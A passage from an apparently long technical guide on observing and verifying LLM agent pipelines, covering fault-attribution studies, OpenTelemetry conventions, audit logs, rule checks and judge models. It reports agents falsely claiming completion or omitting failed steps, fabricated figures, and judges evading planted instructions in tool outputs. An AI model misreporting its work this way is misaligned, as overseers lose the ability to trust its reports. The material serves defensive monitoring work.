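| Magentic-One | An orchestrator directs a fixed team of agents | 91 |
| SWE-Agent | A single agent edits and tests code | 44 |

The tasks came from public benchmarks of research, web assistance and software repair. A proxy between each system and its model recorded every request and reply. Each trace contains the complete input and output of every step and any raw tool logs. It also contains metadata, which consists of the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

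Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled the responsible component and the decisive step in each run. They defined the decisive step as the earliest one at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch an error and missed it, they blamed that component. Under this rule, the decisive step in the refund run would move from step 2 to step 4 if the policy module was supposed to check that the policy was current.

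The annotators found it hard to agree on the labels. Before they discussed the difficult cases, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A diagnoser that disagrees with the final label is therefore not always clearly wrong.

Chen and colleagues then gave the traces to a diagnoser, a language-model agent that could list all the outputs and open the input of any step. They hid some of the fields and compared the results:

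| What the diagnoser could see | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No step inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Hiding both the inputs and the metadata cut step accuracy from 30% to 17%. The paper describes this 13-percentage-point difference as a 76% improvement from complete traces, which is a relative figure. Inputs mattered more than metadata for finding the step. Step accuracy also fell, from 28% to 16%, with a simpler method that put the whole trace into one prompt.

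The older Who&When collection contains only agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues examined its 184 failed runs and judged that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably find the cause of the failure from the outputs alone.

In another condition, the diagnoser could replay the run. It proposed up to three suspect steps, reran the system up to each one, changed that step's input to steer it away from the suspected error, and watched the next three steps. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and component accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. The gain in step accuracy is only six or seven more runs out of 220, which could easily be chance. Hiding fields had a much larger and more convincing effect.

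All of these figures come from tests in which the diagnoser had the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests. Without either, step accuracy with complete traces was 26.1%, or 27.6% with replay. These lower figures are more realistic for a team investigating a live failure, because it often won't have a reference answer.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. The diagnoser identified 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning error may have no visible effect until a later step fails.

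The diagnoser in the main tests was GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models may well find more of the faults, but they still can't read a prompt that nobody saved. The experiment is good evidence for recording inputs and configuration, but because it removed whole groups of fields at a time, it doesn't show how much any single field, such as a document version, contributes.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

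A team can invent its own field names, but then monitoring software from another company won't know what they mean. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI provide shared names, most of which begin with `gen_ai`. Each span has an operation name, and the main ones would fit the refund run like this:

| Operation | What the span covers | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | A call to an agent | The whole request |
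| `chat` | A model call | Rewriting the search query |
| `retrieval` | A document search | Looking up the policy |
| `execute_tool` | A tool call | Reading the order, paying, sending the message |
| `embeddings` | Turning text into numbers that a search can compare | Part of the lookup, if the search works this way |
| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service | None |
| `invoke_workflow` | A call to a workflow, such as a pipeline of several agents | None |

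The conventions also set a requirement level for each attribute. For a call to an agent, OpenTelemetry requires only the operation name and the model provider in every case. Instrumentation must add some other attributes when they apply or are available, including the agent's name and version, the conversation identifier, the requested model and the type of any error. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the model that answered, the temperature (a setting for how random the replies are) and the token counts.

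In OpenTelemetry, the message history, the model's output, the system instructions and the tool definitions are all opt-in, because messages may contain personal data and tool definitions can be very long. A developer can therefore follow every OpenTelemetry rule and still record almost none of the step inputs that mattered so much in TraceElephant. A team that wants to trace faults in content has to turn these fields on.

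Even then, the standard fields may be too thin. According to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of the attributes, the record of each retrieved document should contain at least an identifier and a score. In the refund run, this minimum would be:

`[{"id": "refund-policy", "score": 0.91}]`

This record follows the convention but doesn't show which version of the policy the search found. The team can fix this by putting the version in the identifier, as in `refund-policy-v3`, or by adding a custom field.

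Tool results have a similar gap. The attribute for a tool's result applies only if the call succeeded, and `error.type` holds a broad class of error, such as `timeout`. When the payment service rejected a request in the refund workflow, the useful information was in the message that named the missing field. A team should make sure it has a place to record such messages.

The same list contains no attributes for memory, plans or human approval. OpenTelemetry has moved the conventions elsewhere, and the newer version may have added some.

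That move has caused confusion about whether the conventions are stable. In June 2026, version 1.42.0 of OpenTelemetry's general conventions transferred the generative AI part to its own repository so that it could develop at its own pace, according to *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), a newsletter from the monitoring company Datadog. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice confirms the transfer. Some websites reported that the generative AI conventions became stable that month, but Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that the new repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. Datadog's summaries up to October mention no stable release either, though they are too short to rule one out.

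"Development" status means that names can still change, and they often have. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a dashboard that filters on the old name would miss data from any component that has switched to the new one. Version 1.40 added the retrieval span, and version 1.41 added a count of the tokens a model uses for reasoning.

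Different parts of one agent may also follow different versions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says older instrumentation should keep using the old names by default. Developers can request the new names by including `gen_ai_latest_experimental` in the `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` setting. The programme of Observability Summit North America (2026), an industry conference, described adoption in May as uneven.

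Teams can repair some of this after the data leaves the agent. In May 2026, Datadog reported a new processor for OpenTelemetry's Collector, the program that receives and forwards traces. The processor converts the names used by OpenInference and OpenLLMetry, two other sets of conventions, into OpenTelemetry's own. It can't supply content that the instrumentation never captured. Teams should also record which version of the conventions each component uses, so they can interpret old traces after the conventions next change.

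### Gaps in a real log

Anthropic has published the log schema, including its limits, for Claude for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook, an add-in that lets Claude read and edit a user's documents and mail. A company can have the add-in send traces to the company's own server for auditing. Anthropic defines five types of span: the user's whole turn, each model call, each tool call, each automatic summary of a long conversation, and each uploaded file.

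By default, the add-in cuts each prompt, reply, tool input and tool output at 4,000 characters, a little over a page of text, and marks the cut. If an agent read a ten-page refund policy with the time limit on page three, the trace would not include the limit. The company can raise the maximum to 32,000 characters, but Anthropic warns that many databases shorten or drop oversized values. If a database drops the span, the whole step disappears from the audit trail.

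The log omits Claude's replies when a company configures it in Claude's admin console, or when the company connects to Claude through its own cloud provider or gateway. If the company instead uses a settings document managed by an administrator, as with Claude for Government, the administrator can choose to include the replies.

The trace also omits Claude's multiple-choice clarifying questions and the user's answers. Suppose Claude asks whether to correct one sheet or the whole workbook, and the user chooses the whole workbook. An auditor would see edits to every sheet but not the answer that explains them.

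The approval field is the easiest to misread. It is called `tool.accept_decision`, but it doesn't record what the user decided. The add-in sets it when a tool starts, according to whether the tool needs approval at that moment:

| Value | Meaning when the tool starts | What can happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `manual` | The user has to approve before the tool runs | If the user declines, other fields record a failure and the reason `user_rejected` |
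| `auto_accept` | No approval needed | Some tools still ask during the run, and the span reports success even if the user declines the change |
| `deferred` | No approval needed yet | Some tools ask during the run if they reach a sensitive step, and others never ask |

An auditor can often work out the user's answer from the other fields, but searching this field alone can give the wrong result. Scripts written by Claude can change documents, but the tool that runs them usually has the value `deferred` in two of the three permission modes, "Ask before edits" and "Accept all edits". An auditor who searched for `auto_accept` to find unapproved changes would miss the deferred ones. Anthropic advises searching for the script tool by name.

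Tool names are also a problem because every tool that reaches the add-in through an MCP connector appears on spans as `mcp_tool`. If an agent used one connector to read orders and another to issue refunds, an auditor would have to tell the calls apart by their inputs.

Engineers can't use the add-in's warning messages to count failures either, because the add-in sends a warning for only about one in a hundred errors in Claude's scripts. They can calculate a failure rate from the tool spans, which record whether each call succeeded.

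An approval record for the refund payment could avoid most of these problems with a few more fields:

```
{
  "action": "pay customer",
  "amount_usd": 120,
  "arguments_hash": "c07e...",
  "approval_required": true,
  "request_shown": "Refund $120 for an order placed 45 days ago?",
  "answered_by": "employee 208",
  "answer": "approved",
  "answered_at": "2026-12-03T10:42:07Z"
}
```

The hash ties the answer to one exact set of arguments, so a later payment of a different amount would not match it. The text of the request also matters in an investigation. In this example, the employee saw that the order was 45 days old but not which policy the agent had applied, so they had little chance of noticing the error.

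### Reasoning and permissions

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, reviewed 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026, some of which described logging systems for agents. Most of these systems recorded inputs, outputs, timings and the context of each event. Fewer recorded the agent's reasoning, such as plans and explanations for an action, or the permissions that allowed the action.

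Wang and colleagues attribute this to how easily software can capture each kind of information. A wrapper around the payment tool automatically receives the amount and the result, but it receives the rule that allowed the payment only if other code passes it along. The survey excluded industrial documentation, so the balance may be different in commercial products.

An agent's name in the log doesn't show whether the agent had authority to act. The survey describes a system by Mishra and colleagues that places a gateway between agents and tools. The gateway intercepts each delegated call, so it can link the action to the authority behind it.

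Reasoning is harder to recover later. The survey also describes Watson, a tool that reconstructs plausible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may help an engineer form a theory about a failure, but it is a guess about what the original model did. A team that stores it should label it as inferred so that later readers don't mistake it for text the agent produced during the run.

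### Why the agent's own account is not enough

The model's progress updates, its final report and even the reasoning recorded during the run are only its own account. They can be false, like the claims of completion on AppWorld, or leave out an obstacle that blocked the work.

A team can instruct its agent to report every obstacle, but it should not count on the instruction to make the reports complete. A new model might do its tasks better but report on them less completely, so a team that relies on such reports would have to retest them after each model upgrade.

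The refund agent could fail in this way at step 3. Suppose the order tool returns "record not found", and the agent takes the purchase date from the customer's email instead. Its final report reads: "I checked the order, confirmed that it was within the refund period and paid the customer." An engineer with only this report would assume that the agent had read the order. The tool record would show that it had not:

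```
{
  "tool": "read order",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1047"},
  "raw_result": "record not found",
  "status": "error"
}
```

The harness writes this record as soon as the tool returns, before the model's next reply, so the model cannot leave out the error. This works only if ordinary code writes the log. If the agent keeps the log itself, for example by calling a tool that saves notes about its progress, the log can have the same omissions as the final report.

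Tool records can also miss errors, because a tool can return a success code with a wrong result, as in *SilentProbe*. For payments, the team still needs to compare its records with the provider's own list of refunds.

The agent's account is still worth keeping because engineers can compare it with the tool records. They could search for runs in which a tool call failed but the final message mentions no problem. In some of these runs, the agent will have retried successfully and had nothing to report. The rest are worth checking, even if no customer has complained.

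## Checking component outputs with fixed rules

Good records let an engineer explain the wrong refund after the shop has paid it, but preventing the payment requires checking the agent's work during the run. The simplest checks are fixed rules in ordinary code, which need no second model and always give the same result for the same input.

A developer could instead put a rule in the prompt, such as "never refund more than $200". *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks rules by how strongly the program enforces them. A "prompt-only" rule depends on the model following it. With a "code-checked" rule, the program rejects or repairs any value that breaks it. With a "capability-bound" rule, the agent has no means of breaking it, for example because it has no payment tool. When an agent needs the tool to do its job, code checks are the strongest option left.

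### From formats to sources

The main kinds of check, from the cheapest to the strictest, are:

| Check | What goes in | Test | What comes out | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and type | A model's reply or tool call | Does it have the required fields, with the right types? | The values, or a list of faulty fields | $1,200 instead of $120 |
| Range | One value | Is it within set limits? | Pass or fail | $110 instead of $120 |
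| Precondition | A proposed tool call and the current state of the system | Do the conditions for this call hold? | Permission, or a reason for refusal | A breach of a condition that nobody wrote down |
| Postcondition | A tool's result | Does the result have the properties the tool should guarantee? | The result, or an error | A plausible but wrong value |
| Rule across steps | The trace so far and the next call | Did the required earlier steps happen? | Permission, or the name of the missing step | An earlier step that ran but gave the wrong answer |
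| Source check | A claim or argument, and the recorded tool outputs | Does the value come from the cited output? | The source, or "not found" | A source that is itself wrong |

Format checks usually rely on a JSON schema, a machine-readable list of the fields and types that structured text must have. A program can check the model's reply against the schema afterwards, or it can prevent format errors through *constrained decoding*. With this method, the software blocks any token (a word or part of a word) that couldn't continue a valid reply at each step. The reply then fits the schema unless a length limit cuts it off. But if the schema requires a refund reason code and the model has no basis for choosing one, it must still pick one, so the schema should allow a value such as "unknown".

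*AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) attributes nearly 38% of task failures in production systems to parsing problems, in which the next component can't read the format of a model's reply. The paper's own tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so the share may be lower now.

*Contract2Tool* (2026) distinguishes a tool's schema, which describes how to call it, from its contract, which describes when a call is appropriate (preconditions) and what it changes (postconditions). *StateMirror* (2026) checks preconditions for coding agents by testing each proposed call against the current state of the workspace, for example whether a file the call needs exists. *ToolGate* (2026) also checks the structure, value range and format of each tool's result before it can affect the agent's later steps. The empty list that the people-search service in *SilentProbe* returned for "vice_president"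 could still pass such a check, because an empty list is a valid result.

Some rules concern several steps at once. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, write them as logical formulas over the trace. One rule for an airline agent is that it may cancel a reservation only after confirming that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it:

```
for every call c to "cancel reservation"
there is an earlier call d to "check that no flights were flown"
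with d.reservation = c.reservation
and  d.result = true
```

The third line prevents a check on some other reservation from satisfying the rule, and the fourth rules out a check that found a flight had already been flown. A language model drafts the formulas from the airline's written policy, and people then compare them with the policy clause by clause. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) also separates what the agent must do from a rule's assumptions about the agent's surroundings, which could help an engineer distinguish an agent's mistake from an outage.

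Source checks are strictest when the agent has to cite its sources in a fixed form. *DREAMS* (2025), a system of agents for simulating materials, stores every tool output under a permanent identifier. An agent that uses a value in a later call must cite its identifier, and the call doesn't run unless the value matches the stored one. If the refund agent cited the order tool but used a different purchase date from the customer's email, the call wouldn't run.

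Claims can also lose their sources when one agent hands them to another. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses five tests to detect this. The reply must be valid JSON containing a claim. The claim's support status, source and evidence must each match what the agent received, and its history must list the right number of handoffs. These tests would catch a summary that changed "not checked" to "verified", but they don't check whether the claim is true.

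Ordinary prose is harder to check. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tried to trace the numbers in papers written by AI research agents back to recorded outputs. Searching all the outputs for a matching number found almost every correctly sourced number, but also accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers with a wrong source or none. A long log contains so many numbers that a match is weak evidence. Also comparing each number's context raised precision (the share of accepted numbers that were correctly sourced) from 0.77 to 0.92, but confirmed only 60% of the traceable numbers. A team using this check would have to review the rest by hand or accept them unconfirmed.

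A citation can also be present without supporting the claim, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that current systems often miss this distinction. In *ProvenanceGuard*, Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026) built a checker for this problem and tested it on medical answers. The checker splits an answer into single claims, matches each claim to one tool output, and tests whether that output supports the claim and is the source the answer names. An answer that attributes a clinical trial's finding to a patient's chart would fail, even though the finding is real. The checker applies a fixed rule that any number, date or identifier in a claim must appear in the matched output, but it uses a small language model and a statistical classifier to judge support.

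*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes an unrelated system, also called ProvenanceGuard, that checks each tool call before it runs. It uses a language model to determine whether each argument follows from the user's request or from earlier results. It would block a payment of $300, for example, if the user had asked for $30. Compared with a single prompt to a judge model, it cut the share of faulty runs that got through from 42.9% to 1.8% on one benchmark and from 32.1% to 17.3% on another. On the second benchmark it also interrupted fewer successful runs, 12.8% instead of 30.5%.

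### Four rules for the refund agent

The shop could write these rules for its agent:

```
FORMAT RULE, before paying:
    require amount is a number
    require 0 < amount <= order.total
    otherwise return the error to the agent and allow one retry

VERSION RULE, after the policy search:
    require policy.replaced_on is empty or policy.replaced_on > today
    otherwise fetch the current version
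    if there is none, ask a person

ORDER RULE, before paying:
    decision = latest policy decision for this order in this run
    require decision exists
    require decision.answer = "approve"
    require decision.amount = amount
    otherwise stop the payment

SOURCE RULE, before accepting a policy decision:
    source = recorded output with identifier decision.source_id
    require source exists
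    require decision.day_limit appears in source.text
    otherwise reject the decision and report the missing source
```

In the original refund run, they would give these results:

| Rule | What it would find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A refund of $120 on a $120 order | Pass |
| Version | Version 3 of the policy, replaced on 1 June 2026 | **Fail** |
| Order | An approval for $120 | Pass |
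| Source | "60 days" in the text of version 3 | Pass |

Only the version rule would have stopped the payment, at step 2, before the agent read the order. The other two rules don't test whether the policy was current. The source rule passes because the policy module reported its source correctly, and the order rule passes because the module did approve the refund.

The version rule depends on somebody entering the replacement date. If the shop published the 30-day policy without marking the old one as replaced, all four rules would pass. A separate register of current policies would be safer if the shop kept it up to date. The shop must also decide which date to compare with the replacement date. If customers are entitled to the policy in force when they bought the item, the rule should use the purchase date and run after step 3. The result is the same in this example because the customer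 bought the item in October.

### What to do when a check fails

The program can send the error back to the agent and let it try again. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested what the message should contain. His checks recomputed each run's stated total from the tool results and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. He returned 55 failed runs to their last fact-gathering step and restarted them with different messages:

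| Message to the agent | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| None, just a fresh attempt | 16% |
| Check your work again | 36% |
| Which check failed | 45% |
| Which check failed, with the values found | 36% |

Naming the failed check was the only approach that was clearly better than a fresh attempt after a correction for the number of comparisons. The agents were small models working on simple tasks, so the percentages may not apply to stronger models. Retrying did not help when the tool was broken, because it returned the same bad result.

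Another response is to repair the output. After finding many parsing failures, Mulian and colleagues added a series of parsers to their agents, first a strict one and then looser ones that repair malformed JSON. Repair is reasonable for a missing bracket but risky for an amount or an account number, since it might produce the wrong value. The log should keep the original text next to the repaired version.

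The program can also fall back on a safer output, such as a message telling the customer that an employee will handle the request. Fallbacks can make a repair system look more effective than it is. In one test by Alvarez and colleagues, the repair process resolved all 173 blocked answers, but it resolved 144 of them with a conservative fallback instead of a substantive correction. A system by He and colleagues prepares a plan before the run and checks it against the rules, so a blocked agent can look up which permitted steps remain.

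For serious failures, the program should stop the action or ask a person. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One example is triggered by a money transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. Other rules can stop the agent, run a preset action or have the model re-examine its plan. A person asked to decide should see which rule failed and why. For the $120 refund, a note that the policy was out of date would have revealed the mistake.

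A check can crash, so the team has to decide in advance whether the agent's call should then proceed or be blocked. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, let the call proceed, so that a bug in the check doesn't block correct work. ProvenanceGuard, which checks medical answers, blocks the answer instead. For a refund payment, blocking is the better default, because a delayed refund is easier to correct than a wrong one.

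### How blind retries hide a fault

Many programs retry a failed call automatically and log only the last attempt. Suppose the policy module must return a decision and a reason code, and it responds like this:

```
attempt 1   {"decision": "refuse"}                           rejected: no reason code
attempt 2   {"decision": "refuse"}                           rejected: no reason code
attempt 3   {"decision": "approve", "reason_code": "R2"}     accepted
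```

If the log keeps only the third attempt, it shows an approval. An engineer would never learn that the module had refused the refund twice and that the program had discarded both refusals because of their format.

Retries also hide a component's decline. If each attempt fails independently with probability f and the program allows three attempts, the logged failure rate is f³. If the failure rate per attempt rises from 10% to 30%, the logged rate rises from 0.1% to 2.7%. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the logged rate would usually be higher than f³, but still lower than the failure rate per attempt.

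Each attempt should have its own span that records the attempt number, the full output and the name of any failed rule, so the team can track how often the first attempt fails. The team should also set a low limit on retries, and retry a payment only after confirming with the provider that the first one did not go through.

### How well enforcement works

Several teams have measured both the errors their rules prevented and the correct work they disrupted:

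| System | Task | Without the checks | With the checks | Effect on correct work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Hazardous household tasks for a robot, in ten categories | Robot carried out 0% to 79%, depending on the category | 0% in every category | Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| Airline gates | 50 customer-service tasks, five attempts each | 29.6% of attempts succeeded | 42.0% succeeded | One of the four gates was right in only 5% of its blocks |
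| Dubey's checks | 120 agent runs | No failures flagged | 93% of failures flagged | None of 64 correct runs flagged |
| ProvenanceGuard (medical) | 361 claims in medical answers | 139 unsupported claims | All but one blocked | About 67 of 222 supported claims blocked |

The AgentSpec results partly reflect how Wang and colleagues wrote the rules. In a separate test on risky code, they wrote rules from descriptions of the same risks they then used to test them. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run, but when Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs, they judged 58 harmless. They also had a model write rules from a sample of the cases, and those rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. That figure is a fairer estimate of how well the rules would work on new risks.

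Reddy and colleagues built the airline gates and tested them on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. A gate is a short piece of code that reads the database before the agent changes it and rejects changes that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of failures without the gates, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. The improvement with GPT-4o mini held up in a second test with three times as many attempts. A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once.

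Nearly all of the improvement came from one gate, which checked whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation. It fired 161 times and was correct every time, whereas the gate with the 5% rate was correct in only that share of its blocks. A team should therefore measure each rule separately, and could run a new rule in a log-only mode before letting it block anything. The gates added little in a retail test where the tools already rejected forbidden changes. When a team controls a tool's code, it can build the rule into the tool, so every agent using the tool has to follow it.

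Agents running under Soteria followed the rules in 100% of 207 tasks, against at most 93% for other methods, according to He and colleagues. The software blocks any call that breaks the rules used to measure compliance, so the 100% follows from the design. Task success is the more informative result, and it was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative, depending on the model and the benchmark. Blocking bad actions therefore does not have to make an agent less useful, at least when the agent also has a plan for what to do next.

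### Why not check only the final result?

These rules take work to write and maintain, so a team might prefer a single check at the end. The classic argument for this is in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), which considers a program that copies a file from one computer to another. Even if the network checks every packet, a disk or faulty memory can still corrupt the file, so the program has to compare the finished copy with the original anyway. Once it does that, the checks along the way are no longer needed for correctness.

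"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network that checked data on each link between machines but not inside the machines. One machine occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data internally. The swaps corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printouts.

The refund agent could have an end-to-end check too. Just before the payment, a program would read the purchase date from the order database and the time limit from the shop's register of current policies, and find that the purchase was made 45 days ago but the limit is 30. It would catch the mistake whether the fault lay in the search, the policy module or the agent's memory. Like the file comparison, it covers faults that nobody anticipated.

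An agent can also reach a correct result in many ways. It might read the order before the policy, or search twice, and a rule that required one exact sequence would reject good runs. τ²-bench grades the final state of the database for each task, so it doesn't penalise an unusual sequence of steps. Rules across steps should likewise include only what the result requires. For example, they should require a passed policy check before payment but let the agent look up the order and the policy in either sequence.

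These are good reasons to have a final check, but not to rely on it alone. If the check runs after the payment, the shop has to ask the customer for the money back. The medical scheduling agent that cancelled an appointment before finding a new slot may have had no way to recover the old one. A check therefore has to come before each action that is hard to reverse, so a long run may need several.

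A final check also doesn't locate the fault. It would show that the agent should not have approved the refund, but not whether the search found the wrong policy or the policy module misread the right one. It can also miss the fault when the result happens to be correct. An agent using the old 60-day policy makes the wrong decision only on orders between 31 and 60 days old, so the final check would fail only on those orders. The version rule would fail on the first run that retrieved the old policy.

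Checking early can save work as well. Saltzer, Reed and Clark accepted checks along the way because without them one error means sending the whole file again. In the earlier example, the steps are independent and each is 98% reliable. If a check always recognises a mistake, an agent with only a final check repeats the whole run until every step is correct, which takes an average of 30 / 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55 steps for a 30-step task. If it checks and repeats each step separately, it needs an average of 30 / 0.98 ≈ 31. For a 100-step task, the averages are about 754 and 102. Real checks miss some mistakes and some steps can't be repeated, but the advantage of early checks grows quickly with the length of the run.

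The final check also has to use evidence from outside the agent's own report. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, distinguishes between an authorised call, a successful call and a finished task. It accepts a claim of completion only after verifying every required step against the tool results. For the refund agent, that would mean confirming the $120 payment in the provider's records before telling the customer the money is on its way.

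## Checking component outputs with a second model

A team can use a *judge model*, a language model that checks another component's output, for questions an ordinary program can't answer. Suppose the shop accepts faulty goods after the 30-day limit, and a customer writes on day 45 that the zip on her coat broke the second time she wore it. A program can compare 45 days with 30, but it can't decide whether she has described a fault, because no list of keywords would cover every way of describing one. It also can't tell whether a plan is sensible, a summary matches its source, or an action serves the user's request. The judge makes mistakes too, so the team has to measure how often it is wrong before relying on it.

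### What the judge receives and returns

In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang and colleagues conclude that a verdict drawn from a log needs supporting evidence, a criterion and some form of validation. For the broken zip, the instructions to the judge could look like this:

```
QUESTION   Does the customer's email describe a fault in the product?
MATERIAL   The email, the order record, the current rule on faulty goods
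PASS       The email describes a specific defect that the rule covers
FAIL       The email gives another reason, such as the wrong size
UNSURE     The email doesn't give enough detail
ANSWER     One of the three verdicts, with the exact words that support it
```

The lines from PASS to UNSURE are the rubric, the written standard for the verdict. With a vaguer instruction, such as "rate the quality of this decision", the standard could change from one call to the next. The UNSURE option lets the program send the email to an employee instead of forcing the judge to guess. Because the judge has to quote the email, a fixed rule can confirm that the quoted words appear in it, although the verdict based on them may still be wrong.

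Other judges give a grade. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a judge scores each model call from 1 to 5 on qualities such as sound reasoning, and writes a reason for each score. The call passes if its score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms.

A judge model's score can disagree with its written reason. In one trace, an agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video and made them up. The judge gave the answer 2 out of 5, but its written reason praised the answer for stating the figures correctly, so an engineer who read only the reason would have accepted the answer.

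The information a judge should receive depends on what it is checking. It needs the full source to check a summary, but it may detect hijacked or unauthorised actions better with less information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a dangerous action. It doesn't receive tool outputs either, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them.

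Anthropic tested other arrangements. When the judge also received the explanations and tool outputs, it did worse on a set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly asked for. The chosen arrangement also has a drawback, because the judge's input doesn't show where the agent got a value. In the original refund run, the judge would receive a refund request and a call that pays $120, but nothing about the outdated policy.

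### Calibration against human labels

To calibrate a judge, the team compares its verdicts with human labels marking a sample of steps as right or wrong. Two people should label the same steps separately, since their rate of agreement with each other is a realistic ceiling for the judge's rate of agreement with people.

The team needs to measure both the share of good steps the judge flags and the share of bad steps it misses. A single accuracy figure can make a useless judge look good. If 99% of steps are good, a judge that passes every step is 99% accurate but misses every bad one.

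Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had a similar problem when they trained a small judge. A judge that passes every step gets 100% of the good steps right and 0% of the bad ones, which averages to 50%. They multiplied the two rates instead of averaging them, so such a judge scores zero. A team can use the same product to compare judges.

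Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes many labels. If a judge raises no false alarms on 300 good steps, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 good steps without a false alarm. Errors are rare in ordinary runs, so the team should add known failures to the sample to measure how often the judge misses errors.

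The team also has to repeat the calibration whenever it changes the judge's model or instructions. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) tested a judge that looks for actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions. With a carefully tuned prompt, the judge allowed 98.0% of good runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks. With an untuned prompt, the same model allowed 82.0% of good runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

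### How well judges assess single steps

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs of agents doing tasks such as web research and customer service. Two people labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. A neutral step is a reasonable attempt that achieves little, such as opening a valid link to a page that no longer exists. Steps that depended on an earlier mistake counted as wrong until the agent corrected it.

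The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, matched the final labels on 81.6% of steps, while the two people agreed with each other on 89.1%. A judge that called every step correct would have scored a little over 60%, going by the share of correct steps in the benchmark. The judges that Fan and colleagues examined in detail called too many steps correct and had the most trouble with neutral steps.

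Research runs are harder to judge because they contain so many dead ends. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called TELBench from 1,000 such runs. They divided each run into segments, 12 on average, each with a single purpose such as checking a source. Language models flagged possible errors, and experts made the final decisions. A failed search didn't count as an error, and a tentative guess counted only if the agent later treated it as fact.

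When GPT-5.4 read whole runs from TELBench and listed the faulty segments, its F1 score was 33.9 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of errors that the model flags. The same paper presents DRIFT, a method in which the model lists the claims the agent relied on, checks whether evidence in the run supports each one, and traces which later segments used the unsupported claims. DRIFT raised GPT-5.4's F1 to 52.5, but the share of runs in which it found the first error rose only from 14.9% to 20.8%. Every run in TELBench contains an error, so these scores don't measure how often the model would flag a flawless run.

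Results on TRAIL, an older benchmark, depend heavily on how a team uses the judge. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labelled 841 errors in 148 traces. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for identifying both the location and the type of an error. Madvil and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4 in 2026. When the model read each web-research trace in one go, 29% of the spans it flagged contained a labelled error. Their own system uses the same model to judge spans one at a time and adds some checks on the whole run, and 82% of the spans it flagged contained a labelled error. For coding traces, the share was 7% with the first method and 86% with their system.

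Across TRAIL, 29% of spans contain an error, so GPT-5.4's flags on whole web-research traces were about as accurate as random ones. The 7% for coding is far below chance, possibly because the model had some other difficulty, such as copying span identifiers correctly from a very long text.

The size of the improvement is uncertain for other reasons too. The measure counts how many flags were right but not how many errors the judge missed, so a judge that flagged very little could score well. A measure that counts missed types of error rose much less on the web-research traces, from 0.43 to 0.55. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation tools. They also found inconsistencies in TRAIL's labels. For example, when a model sent a tool malformed arguments, the annotators sometimes assigned the error to the model's span and sometimes to the tool's. Still, the improvement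 is large enough to justify trying to judge one step at a time before paying for a stronger model.

Judging steps separately misses some problems. In the run with the invented figures, the checks on single steps found those figures and the malformed tool calls. Only the checks on the whole run found the irrelevant search results and the agent's failure to change its approach after repeated errors.

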